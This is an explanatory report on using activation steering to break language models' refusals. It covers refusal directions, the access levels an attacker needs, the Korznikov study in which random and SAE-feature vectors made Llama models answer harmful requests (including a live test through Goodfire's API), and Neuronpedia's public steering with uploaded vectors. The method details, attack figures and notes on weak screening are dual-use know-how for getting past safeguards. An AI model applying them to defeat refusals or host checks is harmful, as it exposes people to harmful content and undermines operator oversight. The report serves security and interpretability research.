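# Activation steering as a jailbreak: what access an attacker needs and which hosted services provide it

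## What activation steering is and the levels of access to a deployed model

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes internally as it generates text. Steering usually means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these internal values without changing the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training). Researchers use the method to study what a model represents, and developers use it to set tone, topic or output format without retraining. It can also serve as a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer what its developer trained it to decline, by weakening the model's refusal of harmful requests. Most jailbreaks are text that anyone can type into a chat window, but a steering jailbreak requires access to the internal values, so the risk to a hosted model depends on what the host lets people send.

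### From text to the next token

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the internal state that every layer reads and adds to. GPT-2-XL, which was used in early steering experiments, keeps 1,600 numbers per token, and larger models keep several thousand.

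Each layer makes two additions to the stream. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then works on each token's state separately. If xᵢ is the state of token i when it enters a layer, then, leaving aside normalisation:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into one score for every entry in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

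The intermediate values are the model's activations. In ordinary use they follow entirely from the weights and the text. Steering adds something from outside, at a layer that the steerer chooses:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream activation of one token at that layer, a list of d numbers. The steering vector v is another list of d numbers, whose direction determines what changes. The steering strength α is a single number, positive or negative, that multiplies v. Adding αv to h gives h′, which the next layer receives in place of h. The software repeats this addition as the model generates text, so steering requires access to the running computation, and sending one unusual message at the start is not enough. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) changed the activations at only some token positions, while in *The Rogue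 Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) changed them at nearly every token of both prompt and reply.

Suppose a model's stream holds just two numbers, which are the scores for its only two possible next tokens, "contract" and "wedding", in that order. With h = (2, 1), softmax gives "contract" a probability of 73% and "wedding" 27%. Adding v = (−1, 2) at strength α = 0.5 changes the state to (1.5, 2) and raises "wedding" to 62%. At α = 1 the state is (1, 3) and "wedding" reaches 88%. At α = −1 the state is (3, −1) and "wedding" falls to about 2%. At α = 10 the state is (−8, 21), and the model would write "wedding" at every step whatever the user had asked. A real model has many layers between the addition and the scores, so nobody can calculate the effect directly from the vector alone, but the same failure occurs at high strength.

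*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of steering strength, α, in a simplified transformer that is assumed to have learned its training data perfectly. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than the others, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the text is still coherent. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The peak also moves with the prompt, so a strength that suits one request may be too weak or too strong for another. Experiments on eleven language models showed the predicted patterns. Providers that let users steer a model can therefore change what a vector can do by limiting its strength.

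### Where steering vectors come from

The most common way to make a steering vector is to run the model on one set of prompts that show some property and another set that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. Turner and colleagues did this with a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they steered GPT-2-XL with a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of its completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Later work averaged over many prompts. Both methods require reading activations, which someone who only sends text to a hosted model cannot do. Other researchers search for a vector by gradient descent, which requires still more access.

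Sparse autoencoders supply vectors in bulk. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, with few active at once. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation h of D numbers into a code z of K numbers, with K much larger than D, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

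z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and offsets b, and f and g are simple functions applied to the result. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes with many active entries, while the language model stays frozen. Each entry of z has its own column in the decoder matrix W_d. That column is a direction in the residual stream and can serve as v. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasised that training needs only unlabelled activations. People or programs label each feature afterwards by looking at which texts activate it most. A label therefore describes when a feature fires, and is a weaker guide to all the effects of turning it up.

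The best-known example of activation steering is a harmless one, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a research demo that was online for 24 hours. It was built on a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Visitors could talk to the steered model, but Anthropic had picked the feature.

A steering vector can also be random. Korznikov and colleagues drew each entry from a normal distribution and rescaled the vector to length 1, as a baseline for judging meaningful vectors. Making a random vector requires no prompts or autoencoder, only knowledge of the number of entries, d.

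### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made the link between steering and refusal widely known. It applied the difference of averages to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and kept the vector for each model that did best on held-out instructions. When this direction was removed from the activations, the models answered requests they had refused. When it was added, they refused harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga. Removal differs slightly from steering with a constant vector. If r is the direction scaled to length 1, removal computes h′ = h − (h·r)r, which subtracts however much of r is present. The paper also shows that an edit to the weights has the same effect permanently. The edited Llama-2 7B was tested on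 HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its attack success rate (the share of requests that a classifier counts as answered) was 22.6% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and 79.9% without it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues call their method a white-box jailbreak. An attacker who holds the model can leave out the system prompt, as the paper notes, but a customer of a hosted service often cannot.

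Later studies found more than one such direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from safety refusals to replies that a question is incomplete. Many of these directions differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe cones of directions that can each control refusal. An operator who screened vectors for resemblance to one known refusal direction would therefore probably miss others that also control refusal.

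### Levels of access

An attacker who has the right vector still needs a way to apply it to the model's activations. The table lists the positions a person can hold, ordered by how directly a user can reach the activations. The last two, operator and supplier, are not users. The operator is the company or group that runs the model and decides what its API (the interface through which programs send requests) will accept. A supplier makes vectors that somebody else installs.

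| Position | What the person controls | What the person sees | Can they change activations at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The prompt | The reply | No, only indirectly through words |
| Text plus output controls | The prompt, and biases on particular tokens or the opening words of the reply | The reply, sometimes with token probabilities | No |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Training examples, then the prompt | The tuned model's replies | No, training moves activations in ways the customer cannot specify |
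| Steering from a menu | The prompt, a feature from a list, its strength | The reply and the feature labels | Yes, along the directions on offer |
| Steering with an uploaded vector | The prompt, any vector, its strength | The reply | Yes, wherever the API applies the vector |
| Full white-box access | Weights, activations, system prompt | Everything inside the model | Yes |
| Operator | The model, the API and any steering that applies to all users | Everything inside the model, and the traffic | Yes |
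| Supplier of vectors | The numbers in a vector and the label on it | Their own tests, not the users' conversations | Only through whoever installs the vector |

Every prompt changes a model's activations, but a text-only user chooses only the words, and the weights determine which activations they produce. Output controls do not change this. A token bias is added to a token's score after the last layer has finished, so it can force or forbid a word without changing the computation that led up to it. A prefilled start to the reply is more text, placed where the model would otherwise have begun its own answer. Token probabilities can only be read, though they can reveal more than a host intends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used them to recover a model's hidden dimension, d. An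 attacker would need d to build a random vector, but it would be useful for that only if some other part of the API accepted vectors.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but it gives less direct control over the activations than steering does. The customer supplies examples of desired replies and the operator's software runs the training, so the customer can't set the activations directly. Even so, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a small number of hostile training examples could undo a model's safety training. The table is therefore ordered by how precisely someone can reach the activations, not by how much harm they could do.

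In both steering positions, the user can write to the activations but not read them. The positions differ in who picks the directions. With a menu, the operator can test each feature, leave some out and cap the strength. With uploads, the operator receives a list of numbers with no description of its effect. A menu gives the operator less control if users can combine features freely. An SAE has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so a user who can combine enough of them at arbitrary strengths could in principle build almost any vector. The limit on features per request therefore affects security, even if the host chose it for convenience.

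Open-weight models give white-box access, so anyone with the hardware can download one, compute a refusal direction and apply it without permission. A host that serves the same model and accepts uploaded steering vectors adds computing power for models too big to run locally and a place to use vectors computed elsewhere. A steering API would matter more for a model whose weights are secret, because outsiders would otherwise have no way to change its activations directly. Prompts and fine-tuning change them only indirectly.

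The operator can do everything a white-box user can, and can do it to everyone's conversations at once. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which a developer applies a fixed steering vector for a useful purpose, such as stricter formatting, and the attacker can only send prompts to the steered model. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's model usually has less access than the operator. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it typically has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights. It could steer the model only if its provider let it.

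A supplier controls the content of a file and may never send the deployed model a request. The supplier's influence depends on how carefully the operator or user checks the file before loading it. The same is true of whoever trains the SAE behind a menu, because the vectors are that SAE's decoder columns and users choose among them by the trainer's labels.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

Writers on AI security usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopts these terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a person design inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as some activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The paper's table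 of techniques lists attacks on a model's internal states as unavailable to black-box and grey-box auditors. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any process on the model through an interface but not copy its parameters.

Authors define the access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues had put it above that level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for a company that has logs but not weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box" to mean full access to activations, weights and architecture.

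These scales were developed around the work of auditors and investigators, and they mostly treat the ability to change a model's internals as including the ability to view them. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, classify viewing activations as grey-box access, and both viewing and changing them as white-box access. A customer who uploads steering vectors can change activations but not view them. That customer has no weights and sees only text, yet does something the scales reserve for white-box access. An author who uses one of the existing terms for this must therefore choose whether to classify access by what the customer can view or by what they can change.

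Papers on activation steering define "black-box" access differently. Korznikov and colleagues write that one of their attacks needs only black-box API access, by which they mean that the attacker can steer the model and read its replies but cannot see weights, gradients or output scores. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define a black-box interface as one where text is the only control, so they count steering as white-box by definition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also treats steering as requiring white-box access, and the black-box attacker that Xiong and colleagues describe has no control over the steering. Korznikov's attack could not run on a black-box interface as Mishra and colleagues define it, because the attacker would have no way to enter a vector.

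Whether black-box access is enough to jailbreak a model by steering depends on what "black-box" means. If it means that the weights are hidden but the API accepts steering, results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it is enough for the open-weight models they tested. However, the attack they describe as black-box uses a vector the attacker makes, which an API with a fixed menu of vectors would not accept. If it means text access only, the attacker cannot steer at all, and the question becomes whether a prompt could have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces the steered internal states exactly, though *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports text that reproduces part of the behaviour.

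## Goodfire's steering API and the study that broke refusals through it

Ember was a hosted service that let customers steer a language model by choosing features from a menu. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, launched it on 23 December 2024 and called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Ember ran two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). Early users included the online retailer Rakuten and two firms that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

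Goodfire removed features with harmful meanings from the menu before customers could use them. Korznikov and colleagues later used one of the remaining features, which had a harmless label, to make the smaller model answer requests it normally refuses.

### Steering through an ordinary API request

Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for new customers, gives three ways to find a feature. Customers could describe the behavior they wanted and let a tool called Auto Steer pick the features and their strengths. They could also search for features by meaning, or supply two sets of example conversations and get back the features that distinguished the two sets. They then saved the chosen edits as a "variant", a short list of changes to apply to the base model, not a new copy of it.

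Ember accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so software written for OpenAI's models could call it with few changes. A request contained the conversation and the name of the base model, plus one extra field for the variant's edits. Customers needed no special hardware or knowledge of the model's layers, because Goodfire had already trained the SAEs, labelled their features and decided where in the network to apply them.

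Customers could also make an edit conditional. In the guide's example, the model becomes funnier whenever it talks like a pirate, and another rule stops the reply if the pirate features become too strong. Goodfire promoted the same mechanism as a defense against jailbreaks. A customer could set a variant to turn up the model's refusal feature when it detected the pattern of a jailbreak. Goodfire reported that this made the model much more robust on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, without reducing its performance. However, the customer wrote these rules and sent them with the request. They could protect a business from its own users, but a customer who wanted harmful answers could leave them out.

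Ember's "inspect" function also showed customers which features were active in a conversation, down to individual tokens, and let them export their activation values for use in other software. This is more than the menu access described earlier, where the user sees only replies and labels, but well short of white-box access. Customers edited features that Goodfire had listed, and the guide describes no way to upload a vector of their own.

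Anyone could download the Llama weights and steer these two models without the API. On 10 January 2025 Goodfire also published the SAEs behind Ember on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as described in its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Each SAE covered one layer, and on average about 91 features were active at a time in the smaller model's SAE and 121 in the larger one's. With the weights and SAEs, someone with suitable hardware could rebuild most of Ember and test features on harmful requests without Goodfire seeing the requests.

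### What Goodfire removed from the menu

In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath lists three measures the company took before releasing Ember. It removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material or malicious behavior. It monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could apply for access by email, and the company said it would review each application carefully.

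As the first measure, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the menu for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B, according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Both figures include dead features, which hardly ever activate and are useless for steering, so the share removed as harmful is unknown and the gap between the two models may have little to do with safety. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire traced them to the training data, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, some of which contain such material.

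The company also argued that publishing SAEs for these models would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. This is a reasonable argument about the harm Ember could do in 2025, but it would not apply to a host that offered the same steering controls for a much stronger model.

A jailbreak vector only has to stop the model from refusing, because the attacker's prompt already contains the harmful request and the model can already answer it. Any feature that disturbs refusal will work, whatever its topic. Removing features by topic makes sense for a different risk, which is that a customer turns up a feature for violence and gets violent text in reply to an innocent question.

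Goodfire had some evidence that features do more than their labels suggest. In a demonstration on the 70B model, it asked about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for pirate speech. The style changed first, then factual errors appeared at higher strengths, and eventually every factual claim in the reply was false. Claude, Anthropic's model, still gave high scores for coherence and pirate style at that point. Goodfire wrote that nobody knew how steering damages factual recall. A customer who read only the feature's label would have had no reason to expect errors about astronomy, and the same could be true of errors in judgment about what to refuse.

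McGrath also described work with Haize Labs that used feature steering to probe models for vulnerabilities. So the company knew that steering could expose weaknesses in a model's training, and it presented this as a use for safety researchers. Its published safeguards do not include a test of whether the features it left available weakened refusal.

### How often an arbitrary vector breaks refusal

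Most earlier work on steering and jailbreaks tested vectors designed as attacks. Korznikov and colleagues asked how often refusal fails when the vector is unrelated to harm. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. They tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and FalconH1 families. Without steering, none of the models complied with any of the requests.

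The main experiments used 1,000 vectors per condition. Some were random, and others were features from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which the study tested features. The researchers set the steering strength as a multiple of the average size of the activations at the chosen layer, which made it roughly comparable across models.

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each reply was harmful. Under its instructions, incoherent or repetitive text was safe even if it mentioned harmful facts, and a reply that did what the user asked counted as compliance even if it included a disclaimer. Human annotators checked 100 replies that the judge had marked harmful, one for each request, and disagreed with six. They did not check replies marked safe, so the number of harmful replies that the judge missed is unknown. Each combination of request and vector produced only one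 reply, because the models always chose the most probable next token. Many services add some randomness, so repeated attempts there might give different results.

The first experiments used a single request and varied the model, layer and strength. At the highest strength tested, Llama 3.1 8B complied with the request under 18% of the random vectors. Falcon3 7B's compliance rate never exceeded 3%, and it fell at higher strengths as the text became incoherent. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers and much less well in late ones.

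The claim that SAE features are more dangerous than random vectors also comes from these single-request tests. With the same model, layer and strength, features produced compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher. Some of these differences rest on very few cases. At the two lower strengths that the paper singles out, two and ten features out of 1,000 broke refusal (0.2% and 1%). At higher rates, a one-point gap could easily be chance, though a four-point gap probably is not. A larger problem is that testing one request cannot show that features are generally more dangerous, particularly since the rest of the study found that a vector's effect depends heavily on the request.

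Korznikov and colleagues then ran all 100 requests at lower steering strengths, chosen so that the models kept most of their general ability. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the results for the two models with the most complete figures.

| Model | Vectors | Where applied | Average compliance over 100 requests | Vectors that broke at least five requests |
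|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 random | Middle layer | 4.6% | 387 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 SAE features | A somewhat later layer | 4.6% | 353 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 random | Middle layer | 3.8% | 313 |

On these figures, features were no more dangerous than random vectors. But the two Llama runs used different layers, because Goodfire had trained its SAE on a layer somewhat past the middle of the network. If later layers are harder to steer, as the single-request tests suggest, features might still break refusal more often than random vectors at the same layer. A matched run over all 100 requests would settle this. The difference matters little to a host, because either kind of vector broke refusal in about one of every 22 attempts on a model that complied with none of the requests without steering.

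The rate of harmful replies also varied widely by subject. Random steering of Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful replies to 13% of attempts in the fraud and deception category, but to only 0.1% in the sexual content and economic harm categories. An operator who tested a steering service with a few requests from a resistant category could easily conclude that it was safe.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a separate audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, found the same kind of damage with vectors for named behaviors. In one case, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80%. These rates are much higher than the averages for arbitrary vectors, but they are not directly comparable because they come from one chosen example.

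### Harmless labels and poor transfer

Of the 1,000 SAE features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request. Korznikov and colleagues looked up the labels of the most effective ones in Goodfire's API and found "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility" (words such as "might" and "could"), "providing a list of options" and "brand identity". The first of these broke refusal on the most requests, 35 out of 100. A feature for Portuguese made Llama 3.1 8B reply in Portuguese, as its label suggested, but the model also answered a harmful request that it had refused before. The most effective features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, so checking for that overlap would not have identified them either.

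Moderation by label could hardly have caught these features. A reviewer would have had to remove features for grammar, lists, marketing and a language, all of which customers would reasonably want. The sample had probably already been moderated. Goodfire states that it removed toxic features from the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B before publishing it, and Korznikov and colleagues cite that release as their source. If they sampled from it directly, all 817 features had passed Goodfire's filter. Goodfire does not say whether it applied exactly the same filter to Ember's menu, but it describes the filtering in similar terms for both.

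A host is unlikely to find the dangerous features by trying each one on a handful of harmful requests, because a feature that breaks the model's refusal of one request does not tend to break its refusal of others. Korznikov and colleagues took features that had broken a refusal in one category and measured how often they also did so in another. The rates were low, and often close to the average for features in general. The only pattern was that features that worked on the more resistant categories were slightly more likely to work on the easier ones. Random vectors behaved in much the same way.

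Because the features transfer poorly, an attacker who learns of one that works on one request can't expect it to work on another. The authors focus on the problem this creates for the host, which can't judge a feature safe after a short test and would have to do a very large amount of work to test everything. Removing every feature that broke the refusal of even one request would have left 183 of the 1,000.

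The attacker's difficulty is smaller than it looks if the service allows repeated attempts. Suppose that each feature has an independent 4.6% chance of breaking a particular request. The chance that at least one of n features succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

which comes to about 90% for n = 50. For a request from the most resistant categories, where the chance per vector was about 0.1%, fifty attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time. Real features are not independent and requests vary within each category, so these are rough figures. Still, the average per vector is a better guide to accidents than to attacks. It describes a customer who turns on a feature for some ordinary purpose and happens to send a harmful request. Someone who wants a harmful answer can change the feature and try again, and a host could look for that behavior in its logs.

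### Which version of the figures to use

The study has two versions, and their headline numbers differ. In the first, dated 26 September 2025, Korznikov and colleagues reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, and that SAE features added another 2 to 4 percentage points.

Korznikov and colleagues' revised version, dated 15 February 2026, makes weaker claims. The range for random steering is now 1% to 13%, and the abstract describes the potential of SAE features as "comparable" to that of random vectors. The listing for the machine-learning conference ICLR uses the revised abstract, so the lower figures are the ones to cite.

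In the revised paper, one figure caption gives 668 as the number of features that broke at least five requests, but the text beside it gives 353. The caption is probably left over from an earlier draft. The lower count fits better with the rest of the paper, since 387 random vectors passed the same threshold at the same average compliance. The conclusion still describes features as posing "comparable or greater risks" and repeats the gain of 1 to 4 points without adding that it comes from a single request.

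The new range of 1% to 13% is not an upper limit either, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 18% in the single-request test. The paper says the range depends on the model and the prompt but doesn't list the runs behind it. The averages over all 100 requests are easier to interpret, because the paper gives the model, the number of vectors and the type of vector for each. They also describe steering that leaves the model useful, as a paying customer would normally want.

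The revision doesn't change the main finding that a model that complied with none of the harmful requests began to comply with some of them when steered with vectors nobody had designed as attacks. It does weaken the case that steering with interpretable features is worse than steering with noise.

### The test on the live service

All of these measurements came from models that the researchers ran themselves. To test whether a public service had the same problem, Korznikov and colleagues applied the "brand identity" feature, one of the most effective in their own tests, to Llama 3.1 8B through Goodfire's API with its default steering settings. The paper shows harmful replies to five requests, two in the main text and three in an appendix.

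In its replies, the model either began with a disclaimer and then did what the user had asked, or presented the harmful material as fiction or as a thought experiment. A criminal could have used some of the replies almost unchanged, while others read more like lurid stories.

Five examples cannot establish a success rate. The researchers chose a feature they already knew to be effective and called the two requests in the main text "representative", but they do not report how many requests they tried or how many the model refused. The test does show that the weakness was present in the service as customers received it. This was uncertain beforehand because Goodfire's software applied the feature in its own way and at its own strength, and either could have removed the effect. A cap on strength stops customers from pushing a feature beyond its normal range, but it would prevent this attack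 only if it were set below the default, which is presumably the strength at which the company found that features do their intended job.

Despite its small size, the test is fairly strong evidence about the menu. Goodfire had promised to remove harmful features, but there was a good reason to keep this one, since a company might well want its chatbot to write in the style of its brand. A more careful reviewer would have kept it too, so the fault lies in judging features by their labels.

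The test provides less evidence about Goodfire's filters. McGrath had written that the company filtered both inputs and outputs, and an output filter ought to be a good defense against steering, since it checks the finished text and does not depend on the model refusing. All five requests came from a public benchmark and were openly harmful, yet the five harmful replies reached the researchers. Perhaps the filters blocked only more serious content, or were not running on that part of the service at the time. The disclaimers and fictional framing may also have made the replies look acceptable to an automated filter. Korznikov and colleagues do not discuss the filters, and their test does not show which of these explanations is right or how well a stricter filter would have worked.

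The practical harm was probably small, because anyone who wanted such answers from Llama 3.1 8B could have downloaded the model and removed its refusal direction. That method is more reliable than searching through features.

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its post on Llama 3.3 70B that the SAE demo interface and API "have been deprecated". The notice gives no reason. The revised paper appeared the same month, but Goodfire has published nothing that connects the two. The company had already written in April 2025 that Ember had grown into a general-purpose platform and that the Llama service was an early application of it.

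### What access the attacks required

Korznikov and colleagues also made combined vectors, which on average produced about four times as much compliance on new requests as random vectors did, although the gain varied widely between models. The researchers describe this attack as black-box, and a caption in the revised paper keeps the phrase "only black-box access". The wording in one of the paper's headings, "requires only steering capability", is more accurate.

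A person with text-only access could not use any of the study's attacks. If a shop had built a customer-service chatbot on Ember, the shop could have edited features in its API requests, but its customers could only have typed messages. Customers might have benefited from weakened refusals if the shop had turned on a feature such as "brand identity" for its own purposes, but they could not have chosen that feature or changed its strength.

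During the live test, the researchers needed only the ability to steer with features chosen from a menu. To find the right feature, they had first tested 1,000 features on 100 requests each, for a total of 100,000 replies, on a copy of the model that they controlled. They could do this because the Llama weights and Goodfire's SAE were both public. If the model were secret, an attacker would have to search for the feature through the API, where every attempt costs money and passes through the host's filters. The calculation above suggests that breaking a single request would take far fewer than 100,000 replies, but the host would still have a chance to notice the search. Goodfire had no such chance with Ember, because publishing the SAE let attackers search on their own copy of the model.

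To use the combined vectors, an attacker has to be able to enter their own vector, whereas Ember's documented controls accepted only edits to listed features. Customers might have approximated a combined vector by editing several listed features together, but the study did not test this on the live service. The researchers also used some white-box information in their experiments, because they set the steering strength from the average size of the model's activations. Trial and error could probably replace that measurement, in which case an attacker who cannot download the model would need only a host that accepts uploaded vectors.

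## Neuronpedia, a public service that accepts uploaded steering vectors

Neuronpedia, a free website for studying the internals of language models, accepts uploaded steering vectors. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began partly as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons, and became a research platform in early 2024. Neuronpedia dates its API to March 2024, nine months before Goodfire called Ember the first of its kind. Decode Research runs the site, with support from Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic, among others.

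Neuronpedia puts research groups' newly published autoencoders and methods online for other people to try. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes tools that need "no setup and no GPU" (the type of processor that runs large models). Visitors can search more than 50 million features and vectors by their explanations.

### Which models visitors can steer

In late November 2026 Neuronpedia listed 43 models, all open-weight, of which 33 were versions of Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The models ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion according to FriendliAI's *What is DeepSeek-V4-Flash-4E?* but uses only 13 billion for each token.

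Visitors can steer only the listed models that have inference enabled, meaning that Neuronpedia keeps them running on its servers, according to its *Steering* guide. Other entries hold only stored data. On the page for Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, for example, Neuronpedia tells visitors to contact the team if they want to run the model.

Neuronpedia's steerable models include Gemma 2 2B, which the guide uses in its examples, and Llama 3.1 8B, which Korznikov and colleagues attacked through Ember. The largest with confirmed steering is Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* dates the start of steering on that model to 22 November 2025. A year later, Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page still offered live searches on it. Ember's two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, have therefore remained steerable after Goodfire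 retired its own service, and Neuronpedia uses Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model.

Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, shows the site's new software running DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the Jacobian lens, which displays the concepts a model represents at each token, but does not say whether visitors can steer the model.

One closed model, Claude Haiku 3.5, also appears on the site, where visitors can browse graphs of its internal computation that Anthropic had published in a paper. The graphs don't give visitors access to the model.

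### What a steering request can contain

On the website, a visitor picks a model, searches for features or enters their identifiers, and sets a positive or negative strength for each one with a slider. Another setting multiplies all the strengths at once. Programs can do the same by sending API requests to either of two endpoints, one that continues a piece of text and one that answers chat messages. A request can combine several features, and the guide gives no maximum for their number or strength.

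Website visitors must sign in to add their own vector. They can also upload one through Neuronpedia's Python library, which requires a free API key. The user supplies the vector's numbers, a label, a default strength, and the model and layer where the vector applies. The uploaded vector gets its own page, like any feature in the catalogue.

Every steering request returns two replies, one from the unsteered model and one from the steered model. Comparing them helps a researcher separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the prompt, and would show an attacker at once whether a vector had turned a refusal into an answer. Visitors can also make the sampling more random, so repeating a request with the same vector can produce different replies.

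### Three ways of applying a vector

Neuronpedia offers three steering methods. In the table, u is the steering vector v scaled to length 1, and h·u is how much of that direction the activation h already contains. The two examples use a stream of two numbers, a steering vector of (1, 0), so that u and v are equal, and a strength of 2.

| Method | Calculation | If h = (3, 4) | If h = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
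| Simple additive (the default) | h′ = h + αv | (5, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Orthogonal decomposition | h′ = h + (α − 1)(h·u)u | (6, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Projection cap | h′ = h − max(0, h·u − α)u | (2, 4) | (0, 4) |

Simple addition, the method described at the start of this report, shifts the activations by the same amount whatever they contain, so it can introduce a concept that is absent from the prompt.

Orthogonal decomposition splits the activation into the part along the vector and the rest, then multiplies only the first part by the strength. Nothing changes if the direction is absent, as in the last column, or if the strength is 1. A strength of 0 removes the part along the vector, which is the operation Arditi and colleagues used to suppress refusal. Their success rates do not directly apply here because they removed the direction at every layer, while an uploaded vector belongs to one layer.

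With a projection cap, the strength sets a ceiling on the part of the activation that lies along the vector, and the software trims only what exceeds it. This suits a safety measure that should do nothing in ordinary conversation. Neuronpedia built the cap for the Assistant Axis, a project with Anthropic that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant persona and stops it from drifting too far. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, describe a public demo on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that the capped version is better at avoiding harmful and sycophantic replies and at resisting jailbreaks, but is "not unbreakable", and they invite visitors to red-team it (attack it to find where it fails).

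A cap protects a model only if the operator applies it to every request. Visitors to the demo see the uncapped reply beside the capped one, and on the general steering page they choose the steering method.

### Why a moderated menu would not limit users

Neuronpedia's users have the level of access described earlier as "steering with an uploaded vector". They can also read activations to some extent, by sending a prompt to Llama 3.3 70B and getting back the features the prompt activated most at each token.

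Goodfire could decide which directions its customers chose from. Neuronpedia has less control, because if it deleted a feature from its catalogue, a user could still take the same direction from the published SAE and upload it as a custom vector. Users can also upload vectors that don't come from an SAE. The guide suggests making them from contrasting sets of prompts, and the upload format would also accept random numbers.

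Screening uploaded vectors would be no easier than screening Ember's menu of features. Comparing Ember's features with the refusal direction would not have caught the dangerous ones, and neither would a short test on harmful requests. Labels would help even less on Neuronpedia, because the uploader writes them.

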